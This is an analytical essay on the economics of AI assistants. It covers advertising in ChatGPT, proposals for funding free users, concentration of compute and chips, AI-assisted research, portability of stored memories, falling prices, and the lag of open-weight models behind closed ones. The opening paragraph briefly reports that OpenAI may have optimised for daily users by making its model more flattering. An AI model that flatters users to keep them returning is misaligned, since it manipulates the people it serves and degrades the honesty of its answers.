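Hitzig also cites reports that OpenAI was already optimising for daily users, probably by making the model more flattering. The GPT-4o update partly supports this, since return visits reportedly influenced the decision to release it, but the update came long before the advertisements. Even companies that sell only subscriptions evidently have reasons to want people back every day, and advertising adds another.

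Finally, she argues that the public faces a false choice between a technology that exploits its users and one that only the wealthy can afford. She proposes three ways to avoid both.

### Other ways to pay for free users

One alternative to advertising is a cross-subsidy, in which a business that uses AI for valuable work, such as a property website that generates its listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households, and many states add a similar charge to electricity bills.

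The Frankfurt and Vienna researchers estimate that serving a free user costs roughly $5 a year. A billion free users would then cost about $5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's annualised revenue. If that estimate is roughly right, advertising is not the only way to fund the free version in its present form, though it could pay for a better one. But regulators impose the telephone charge on every carrier, whereas a single AI company that raised its business prices by 10% to subsidise free users would give its customers a reason to switch to a competitor. A voluntary subsidy also has to come from profits, and OpenAI has been losing money.

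Hitzig's second proposal would allow advertising but give a board binding authority over how the company may use conversations. The board would include independent experts and user representatives. She cites two precedents: German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose content moderation rulings Meta has to follow.

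Worker seats on German company boards and Meta's Oversight Board both give less power than they seem to. In Germany's largest companies, the chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and has a casting vote. Workers also have unions and can strike, while a billion users around the world have no obvious way to choose or instruct a representative. Meta's Oversight Board rules on particular posts and has no authority over how Meta selects advertisements. Still, the German example shows that a legislature can give people other than shareholders a formal say in a private company. The NYU center's proposals would be easier to put into practice: regular independent audits, a legal ban on paid influence over answers, and strict separation between the staff who optimise advertising and those who align the model.

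Her third proposal is to put users' data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, stores its members' health records in encrypted form and lets each member decide case by case whether to share theirs with researchers. The members govern its policies at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews requests.

This works for medical research because requests are occasional and the researchers don't already have the data. An assistant, by contrast, has to read a conversation to answer it, and few people would want to approve each advertisement separately. A trust would probably set general rules, much like the personalisation settings OpenAI already offers, but OpenAI could not change the trust's rules by itself. A trust that held people's histories could also help them move to a competitor, which would weaken the lock-in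 that premise 4 depends on.

### How large the advertising business is

Advertising is a small part of OpenAI's revenue so far. The company's total annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Advertising therefore accounted for around 4% before the holidays and 6% at the Cyber Monday peak. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, and at its recent pace it takes in $3 billion in less than five days.

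Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from customers who pay it directly. It took in $20 billion in 2025, before it showed any advertisements, according to *The Batch*'s *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. In October of that year, a reported 35 million of its 800 million weekly users had Plus or Pro subscriptions. Sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. That article also put total annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion, but Mills later reported that this figure was about $20 billion too high, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

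The advertising business has also fallen short of its own targets. In MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott calls the growth amazingly fast but says that OpenAI will almost certainly miss its target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. The published run rates, including the newer figures, imply less than $1.5 billion for the year even if the Cyber Monday rate continued through December.

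One reason may be that the advertisements don't sell much. The Frankfurt and Vienna researchers analysed 1,898 online shops over 60 weeks up to August 2026. For comparison, they used the European Union, which had no ChatGPT advertisements in that period. A visit from a ChatGPT advertisement brought in an average of 89 cents, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a paid Google Search result. Of the 102 shops that advertised on ChatGPT, 82% recorded no purchases from those advertisements. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to give the same return as Google, but the largest account whose price the researchers knew was paying $1.72.

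These figures cover only the first months of a new system, and advertisers' experiences vary. One Canadian agency told MediaPost that a small campaign had produced real clicks but no interested buyers. An American ad buyer reported that after he switched to "Max Results", one of OpenAI's automated bidding options, his campaigns got a higher click rate with OpenAI than on Meta or Google. The threefold rise in the run rate since August suggests many advertisers are willing to keep trying.

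Because the results are weak, OpenAI depends less on advertisers for now, but it also has a reason to make the advertisements more effective. The researchers put advertising income at about $1 a year per free user, a fifth of what each one costs. At the December rate it might be nearer $3. OpenAI's projections assume $102 billion in advertising income by 2030, or about $40 per free user. The rest of the business is also under pressure. In October, *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company expected a total run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year. By the end of November, revenue had been flat for two months and the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

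OpenAI's competitors have made different choices. Google said in January 2026 that it had no plans to put advertisements in its Gemini app, but it shows them in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. Its advertising business brings in $265 billion a year, so it can afford to wait. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its other services. An assistant can therefore support an advertising business without showing any advertisements. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried advertising and gave it up.

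Anthropic has promised never to run advertisements on Claude, and its first Super Bowl campaign mocked OpenAI's plans to run them. Hitzig notes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy, which makes the promise easier to keep. She adds that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each cost $200 to $250 a month.

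## Why AI development favours a few firms

Premise 4 is that few companies will supply AI and that users will find it hard to leave the one they use. Social media became concentrated and hard to leave largely because of network effects, which AI assistants mostly lack. But AI could become so for other reasons. Models are expensive to build, a few companies own most of the chips, and some of those companies already reach billions of people through older products. An assistant also learns about its user over time, which could make it harder to leave, and a company's own AI can speed up the research that produces its next model.

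### What it takes to recover the cost of a model

The cost of training a model is fixed, whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Each answer costs extra to produce, but if customers pay more than that, the company can put the difference towards the cost of training.

Suppose a company spends $2 billion on a model and earns $48 a year from each user after running costs. To recover its money in a year it needs

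$2 billion ÷ $48 ≈ 42 million users

If a price war halves the margin to $24, the firm needs about 83 million customers. It would need the same number if the margin held but a competitor with a better model took its customers after six months, because each customer would have contributed only $24 by then.

A company with many more users than its competitors has a large advantage. If a model costs $2 billion to build, a company with 400 million users spends $5 per user on it, while a competitor with 50 million spends $40 per user on an equally good one. The larger company could cut its margin, before the cost of the model, to $10 per user and still make $2 billion, while the smaller one would lose $1.5 billion at the same margin.

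The same arithmetic limits how many companies can survive. If 250 million people will pay for an assistant and each pays for only one, the market can support six companies at a margin of $48 per customer, or three at $24. A larger market would not necessarily support more. When customers want the best product, companies tend to spend their extra revenue on improving the next one, so the cost of entry rises with the size of the market. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in food industries where companies compete through advertising, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

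Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek applied similar reasoning to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), arguing that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among less capable models. According to Akimitsu's summary in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later paper by the same economists attributes the tendency towards monopoly to economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent. Economies of scope arise when one investment serves several products, as when the same model drafts contracts, writes code and answers patients' questions.

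No company has a monopoly at the frontier so far. Fixed costs are also easier to overcome than network effects, at least for the very rich. A new AI company can buy chips and hire researchers, while money alone doesn't bring people's friends to a new social network. By the end of 2025, xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and SpaceX now owns, was among the five AI developers with the most compute in the world.

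### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent their compute from cloud companies, including some of these five.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied developers were using in December 2025. It measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI.

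| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Where most of it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

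Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, other kinds of AI, and systems that rank posts and ads. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its AI chips about equally between frontier AI and recommending posts and ads. Meta's social media business therefore pays for chips that the company can later move to its AI lab.

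The leading developers' share of compute may not stay this low. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and keep growing a third faster than the world total. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. The projection assumes that financing keeps up with this growth, but spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

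Compute also differs from a network effect in that a person can join two social networks, but two companies can't run different models on the same chip at full speed. When chips are scarce, one company's order lengthens the wait for everyone else. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that this favours firms that can reserve capacity years in advance.

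### How concentrated each layer is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results:

index = (share of company 1)² + (share of company 2)² + … and so on for every company

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculated the index or collected existing values for each step in producing AI.

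| Step | Share of the largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models through OpenRouter | 19% (largest company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

One company, Nvidia, also supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about AI monopolies has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry.

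That conclusion is sound for chips but not for assistants. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models and switch between them with very little effort. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its traffic in July 2026. Hardly anyone who asks ChatGPT everyday questions has heard of OpenRouter. The low index is better read as evidence that when switching is this easy, no company keeps even a fifth of the market.

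ChatGPT is far ahead of other consumer assistants. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around a billion, while the UN put weekly users of all assistants combined at "more than a billion". These counts don't give an exact market share, because many people use several assistants and the dates differ. But ChatGPT very probably has more than about 42% of the market, which is enough to push the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 whatever shares the other companies have.

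Cloud services lie in between. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon had 28% of the market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts their combined share at 67% in the second quarter of 2026, but it seems to calculate shares differently, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean their share grew. New companies can still enter the market. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI chips, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue within two years.

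Every AI developer depends on ASML and TSMC. Both have enormous market shares but no direct relationship with the public, so they can't hold people's attention or read their conversations. Akimitsu shows that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, even a steep price rise barely affects the final price, and that the main danger is being unable to get the input at all. He applies this mainly to minerals such as gallium, of which China produces 99%. Governments have more influence over such supplies than any AI company does, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

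### Better algorithms or more compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress (better training methods) has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This suggests that the companies with the most chips will not always win. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

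That is a small amount of computing. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice, so 10²⁶ calculations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would cost around $170 million. Anthropic could have done the work in about two and a half days on all the chips it was using at the end of 2025. Many companies and most governments could afford a training run of this size, but they would also need to know how to get the same result from it.

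Firms use the remaining chips to run models for customers and test ideas. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not the final training of models it released. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A better method may take little compute to use but a lot to find, because researchers have to try many others that fail.

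Some methods also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A university laboratory that tested it on its own computers could reasonably decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

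By Kaplan's account, then, a leading company needs less compute for any one model than outsiders thought, but to keep its advantage it needs a great deal of compute for experiments and must keep the results secret. Anthropic evidently values this secrecy. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

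Kaplan's figures warrant caution. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind in 2025, so it benefits if investors and customers believe that methods matter more than compute. The claim also covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The most capable ones may have used considerably more. The low figures worried the person who started that discussion because governments can't easily police AI by watching the largest data centres if smaller ones are enough.

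### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A company with a better model can use it to write code and run experiments, which may help it build the next model sooner. Unlike the mechanisms that concentrated social media, this one doesn't require users, so a company could pull ahead of its competitors with a model it has never released.

Leading companies already use AI to develop AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Claude models.

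Neither figure measures the speed of AI development. If Claude writes most of the code but researchers spend their days waiting for experiments to finish, the next model may arrive only a little sooner. METR (2026) wrote in July that there were many credible claims of acceleration but that the size of the effect was hard to tell. In the autumn, METR had far better access to Anthropic but still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

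AI's effect on competition between developers depends on how much more it speeds up the leader's research than its followers'. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and AI lets it do 18 months of research in a year. If its competitor also does 18 months' worth, the lead is unchanged. If the competitor, using weaker models, does only 15.6 months' worth, the lead grows from 3 months of research to 5.4. The lead grows less if the company sells access to its best model, because competitors' engineers can use it too.

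A recent dispute over Anthropic's progress bears on whether such a loop has started. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examines scores on an index that combines many tests of AI models. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and it dominated the frontier for a while. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Many people attribute Anthropic's improvement to the help its researchers get from AI. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had instead caught up in using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a training method that OpenAI adopted first.

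If AI assistance explains the change, Anthropic's lead could keep growing. If nostalgebraist is right, a competitor matched OpenAI's most important advantage in about a year, as should happen in a competitive industry. The data are too sparse and noisy to tell which explanation is correct. Anthropic could probably help settle the question by publishing the evidence it redacted, but it has an obvious commercial reason not to.

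### Familiar products and stored memories

Some AI companies can add AI to products people already use, so they don't have to attract users to a new service. Google can put AI answers at the top of a search page, and Microsoft can add an assistant to office software an employer has already bought. Marciniak describes how one company may run the cloud, build the model, distribute it through an operating system and collect usage data to improve the next version.

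Such distribution gets people to try a product, but it isn't enough to keep them, and a product can succeed without it. ChatGPT reached a billion users without a search engine, phone or office suite to promote it.

The data that firms collect from users could matter more. If each new user supplies data that improve the model, and the improvement attracts more users, a market with several suppliers might tip towards one. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates such a market and varies the strength of this feedback loop to find when competition collapses into monopoly. A simulation can show that a tipping point exists under its assumptions, but we would have to measure the loop's strength in the real industry to know whether we are near it. OpenAI lost its lead to Anthropic despite having far more consumer users and vast quantities of chat logs.

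Stored memories tie people to an assistant more directly. Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about her asthma, her divorce and how she likes emails written would get worse advice at first from an assistant that knew none of it. Sanders and Schneier compare this to the time people spend building a following on a social network. The comparison is only partly right, because personal context is mostly text about one person, who can switch assistants without having to bring followers along.

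Businesses may lose more than individuals by switching AI suppliers. Marciniak notes that once a company has adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier, it has to redo much of that work for another. A hospital might accept steep price rises rather than retrain 5,000 nurses.

### Two attempts to make leaving easier

If personal context keeps people with one company, the obvious remedy is a legal right to take it to a competitor, as Sanders and Schneier recommended in December 2025. The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law at the time. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation has provided part of this right since 2018, entitling people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they provided to a company. But official guidance does not extend this entitlement to what a company infers about someone, and an assistant's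 inferences may be the most useful part of the context.

AI companies have moved faster than legislators to make switching easier, because each wants to recruit the others' customers. In 2026 both Anthropic and Google introduced ways to import memories from competing assistants. In the basic method, a user asks her old assistant to write down what it knows about her, then gives the text to the new one. This needs no common technical standard, and it is simpler than any way Facebook's users had to move their data to a competitor.

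This method is limited because the old assistant decides what to include, the user can't easily tell what it has left out, and a company could make its assistant reveal less. A page of text also can't transfer links to someone's calendar, bank and email, which will matter more as assistants start to do errands instead of answering questions. So far, users have only voluntary tools and a partial European right to portability, and neither guarantees that they can take everything that makes an assistant useful to them.

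The second remedy comes from the American case over Google's search monopoly. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies decision of September 2025 also covers generative AI. He was concerned that Google might spread Gemini with the tactics that had protected its search engine, such as paying to be the default.

The decision bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. Google also cannot require phone manufacturers to take Gemini in order to get its app store, or stop partners from offering a competing AI product on the same device. It must share some of its search index and data on how people use its search engine with qualified competitors, which could help AI companies that need to find current information on the web. A further ruling that December limited default agreements to one year.

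Judge Mehta did not stop Google from paying for default placement, and he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google has enough income to outbid most competitors for that placement every year. The ruling's terms protect a competitor's chance to appear on a phone next to Gemini, but they don't make anyone choose the competitor's product. A higher court could still loosen or strengthen the terms on appeal.

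The two remedies address different parts of premise 4. Portability makes it easier to leave a supplier, and the Google order helps other suppliers reach users. Neither lowers the cost of building a frontier model.

### Signs that the market is still open

The lead in AI has passed from one firm to another, and revenue has moved with it. Between January and March 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, Epoch AI reports, mostly because of demand for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic could hardly have grown that fast if OpenAI's customers had been locked in, although some of its growth came from customers who were new to AI.

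People can also use two assistants at once, which economists call multi-homing. This weakens lock-in because users can try a competitor without giving up their current one. Light users can do this with free versions, but someone who pays $20 a month may hesitate to buy a second subscription. A personal assistant also works best when it has all of a user's context, so multi-homing could become less common as assistants store more of that context.

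Google's results seem to show that even a company with an illegal monopoly can be vulnerable. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google says AI chatbots are hurting its bottom line*, reports that growth in search volume slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, when search revenue was flat. He suggests that people are turning to ChatGPT and other chatbots. But Anat Ashkenazi, the Google executive he quotes, said instead that Google was earning less from searches in its own AI Mode, which gives conversational answers. Google is responding by showing more advertisements there.

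Some of the apparent damage to Google from competitors may come from Google's changes to its own product. But Google probably would not have replaced its most profitable page with one that earns less if people had no alternative. Competition from chatbots may have forced the change without yet taking many searches from Google.

xAI's recent history is less encouraging for anyone who hopes for more competitors. In 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, along with part of a second one. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year. xAI is still expanding the second site for its own use, so it hasn't given up. But the deal shows how compute bought to challenge the leaders can end up working for one of them.

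### What rivalry among a few companies can change

Three or four companies competing hard would be much better for users than one, because competition keeps prices down and gives users alternatives. For example, someone who dislikes advertisements in ChatGPT can use Claude, which has none. People have little means to refuse or correct a decision when power is concentrated, but competition lets them refuse by switching to another company.

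Switching between companies helps users less when all the companies make the same choice. TikTok gave Instagram's users an alternative, and Instagram responded by becoming more like TikTok. If every AI assistant learns from users' approval, or every company shows free users advertisements, users can't avoid these practices by switching. Leaving a company also doesn't give users a say in how it trains its models.

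Marciniak identifies four conditions under which private decisions most threaten people's rights: the service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get those decisions effectively reviewed. Competition between providers directly addresses only the second condition. A man whose bank turns him down based on an AI model's output gains little from having three other models on the market, because the bank chose the supplier and he can't see how the model produced that output.

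The companies also depend on one another. Google rents compute to its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI, and has rented compute from SpaceX. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents to trace such relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They argue that dependencies create power, because a supplier of something scarce can set the terms on which others get it. They also warn about circular financing, in which money passes from one company to the next and back to the first, inflating the companies' apparent value. Their map leaves out private deals, so it can't show how much any supplier has demanded.

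Anthropic buys computing from Google, so a user who leaves Gemini for Claude may still be sending her questions to a Google data centre, and Google still earns something from them. Google has good reasons not to abuse its position as a supplier, since Anthropic is a large customer and can also buy from Amazon.

A few competitors can also agree to act together far more easily than a hundred could. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on how well their models predict text. Each would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. Both men gave safety as the reason. If the laboratories agree on such limits, a handful of competing firms will have jointly decided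 how fast the technology advances for everyone else.

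## How fast capability becomes cheap and copyable

It matters less that a few companies control the best AI if everyone else can have the same capability a few months later. Premise 5 is that they can, because AI quickly becomes cheap and easy to copy. Developers find cheaper ways to reach the same performance, some publish their models' weights, and some train weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones. These routes spread different things:

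| Route | What people gain | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Cheaper use of a model | The company that runs it |
| Open weights | A copy to keep and alter | Computers to run it on, and someone to publish the next one |
| Distillation | Another supplier | That supplier's access to a stronger model |

### Falling prices

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe the method. The researchers took five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For a given score on each test, they found the cheapest way to reach it at different dates. The cost of reaching the same score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year:

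cost after t years = cost today ÷ 13ᵗ

At that rate a $100 task costs about $7.70 after one year and 59 cents after two.

Some prices have fallen much faster. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, 725 times cheaper. A 13-fold annual decline would have cut the cost only about 47-fold in that time.

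Timing explains most of the difference, because costs fall by 66% a quarter soon after a model first reaches a score but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Six quarters at the early rate would make answering a question about 650 times cheaper. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The 13-fold average also includes older scores, as well as games, where costs fell only 7- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

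A different method gives a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, and calculated how the price of a token (a short piece of text, often a word) changed at a given level of capability. The price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. In the main estimate, the whole fall happened in 2025. At 40% a year, $100 worth of tokens would cost $60 after one year and $36 after two.

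The two estimates measure different things. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers everything on sale, including models a careful buyer wouldn't choose. Epoch AI also measures the cost of an answer, which falls if a model needs fewer tokens to reach it. Zhu also tried to measure the cost of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But he had suitable data for only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be cheapest at some point, so he says he can't use his results to test the 13-fold figure.

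Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. The price of a given level of capability falls mainly because companies release better models at similar prices. This may be Zhu's most useful finding for premise 5, because it means the 13-fold fall is available only to customers who can switch models. A business that keeps using the model it adopted in 2025 gets almost none of the benefit.

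Investors may also be funding some of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been able to sell at a loss, so prices could be falling faster than costs. Those prices could rise again if investors stopped covering the losses.

Prices can fall for good without creating any new owners of AI, since OpenAI made both models in the science example. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A customer who is satisfied with last year's performance can buy it from the same company for less.

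### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time:

lag = date an open model reaches a score − date a closed model first reached it

The Beijing company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, compared with 153.5 for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. These scores are estimates with wide margins of error, so a lag calculated from any one pair of models could be wrong by months.

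The latest measurement, from 3 December 2026, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Other general measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. An autumn survey by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported a range of two to five months, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Hugging Face Report* (2026).

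Open models tend to lag further behind on more specialised tests. In September 2026 they were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for hacking and computer security in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. This may be because developers trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, though that would affect the lag only if it helped open models more than closed ones. In November, new tests by the company Artificial Analysis also suggested that Chinese open models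 were weaker than previously estimated (VnExpress' *China's open AI models may be weaker than estimated* (2026)).

All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can test. If a company keeps a stronger model to itself for six months, open models are further behind the true frontier than outsiders can measure.

Still, a lag of three to ten months is short by the standards of most industries, and the performance gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared open and closed models of the same period using a combined score from four tests. Meta's Llama 2, the main open model of 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May.

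### Who publishes weights, and who can run them

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek fill most of the top places on Hugging Face, and other developers have built more than 170,000 models from Qwen alone. In the United States, OpenAI, Google and Amazon have published weights, but generally not for their best models. Some publishers attach conditions to their licences.

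Anyone can download these files, but running a model takes enough memory to hold all its weights at once. Developers often compress each weight to half a byte, and the minimum requirements below are based on that size. For comparison, an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Weights | Memory needed | Smallest practical hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 gigabytes | A good gaming graphics card |
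| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One H100 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 H100s |

These figures leave out the extra memory a model needs for each conversation. At $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 18 H100s all year would cost almost $400,000. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but a household couldn't. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). If the best open models keep growing at that rate, fewer people will be able to run them at home.

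Smaller models partly make up for this. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier. A person with a good gaming computer could therefore own a model roughly as good as those the leading companies had been selling a year earlier, and use it without sending her questions to anyone.

Most people who use the largest open models will rent them from a hosting company such as Together or Fireworks. Like ChatGPT's users, they won't have the model themselves, but they will have more choice of supplier because several companies can host the same weights. A customer who dislikes one host's prices or privacy terms can move to another without changing models, which makes it hard for hosts to charge much more than their costs.

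Competition of this kind also limits what closed developers can charge. The Hugging Face survey compares GLM-5.2, listed at $4.40 per million tokens of output, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. GLM-5.2 did better in a test of designing web pages from a single request. But Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose, so customers with harder tasks may still have good reason to pay more.

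### Learning from a stronger model

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much easier than having the new model work out the answers itself. A model might have to attempt a hard programming problem hundreds of times before it finds a solution that works, but a model trained on that solution can skip the failed attempts. Developers also use the method openly on their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones.

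On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claim that since late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions. The advisory listed the models each company had targeted and how the company had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The list includes all four Chinese developers whose models appear above, so the accusation concerns most of the leading open-weight models.

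People who agree that distillation took place disagree about how much it explains. In the advisory, the agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. Earlier in the year, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made the weaker claim that it was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

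The published amounts don't show how much distillation contributes to a model's skill. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be well under 1% of the text. But most of that text is ordinary writing from the web, while the distilled tokens could be worked solutions to problems that a weaker model fails to solve. Distillation could therefore account for a large share of the model's skill.

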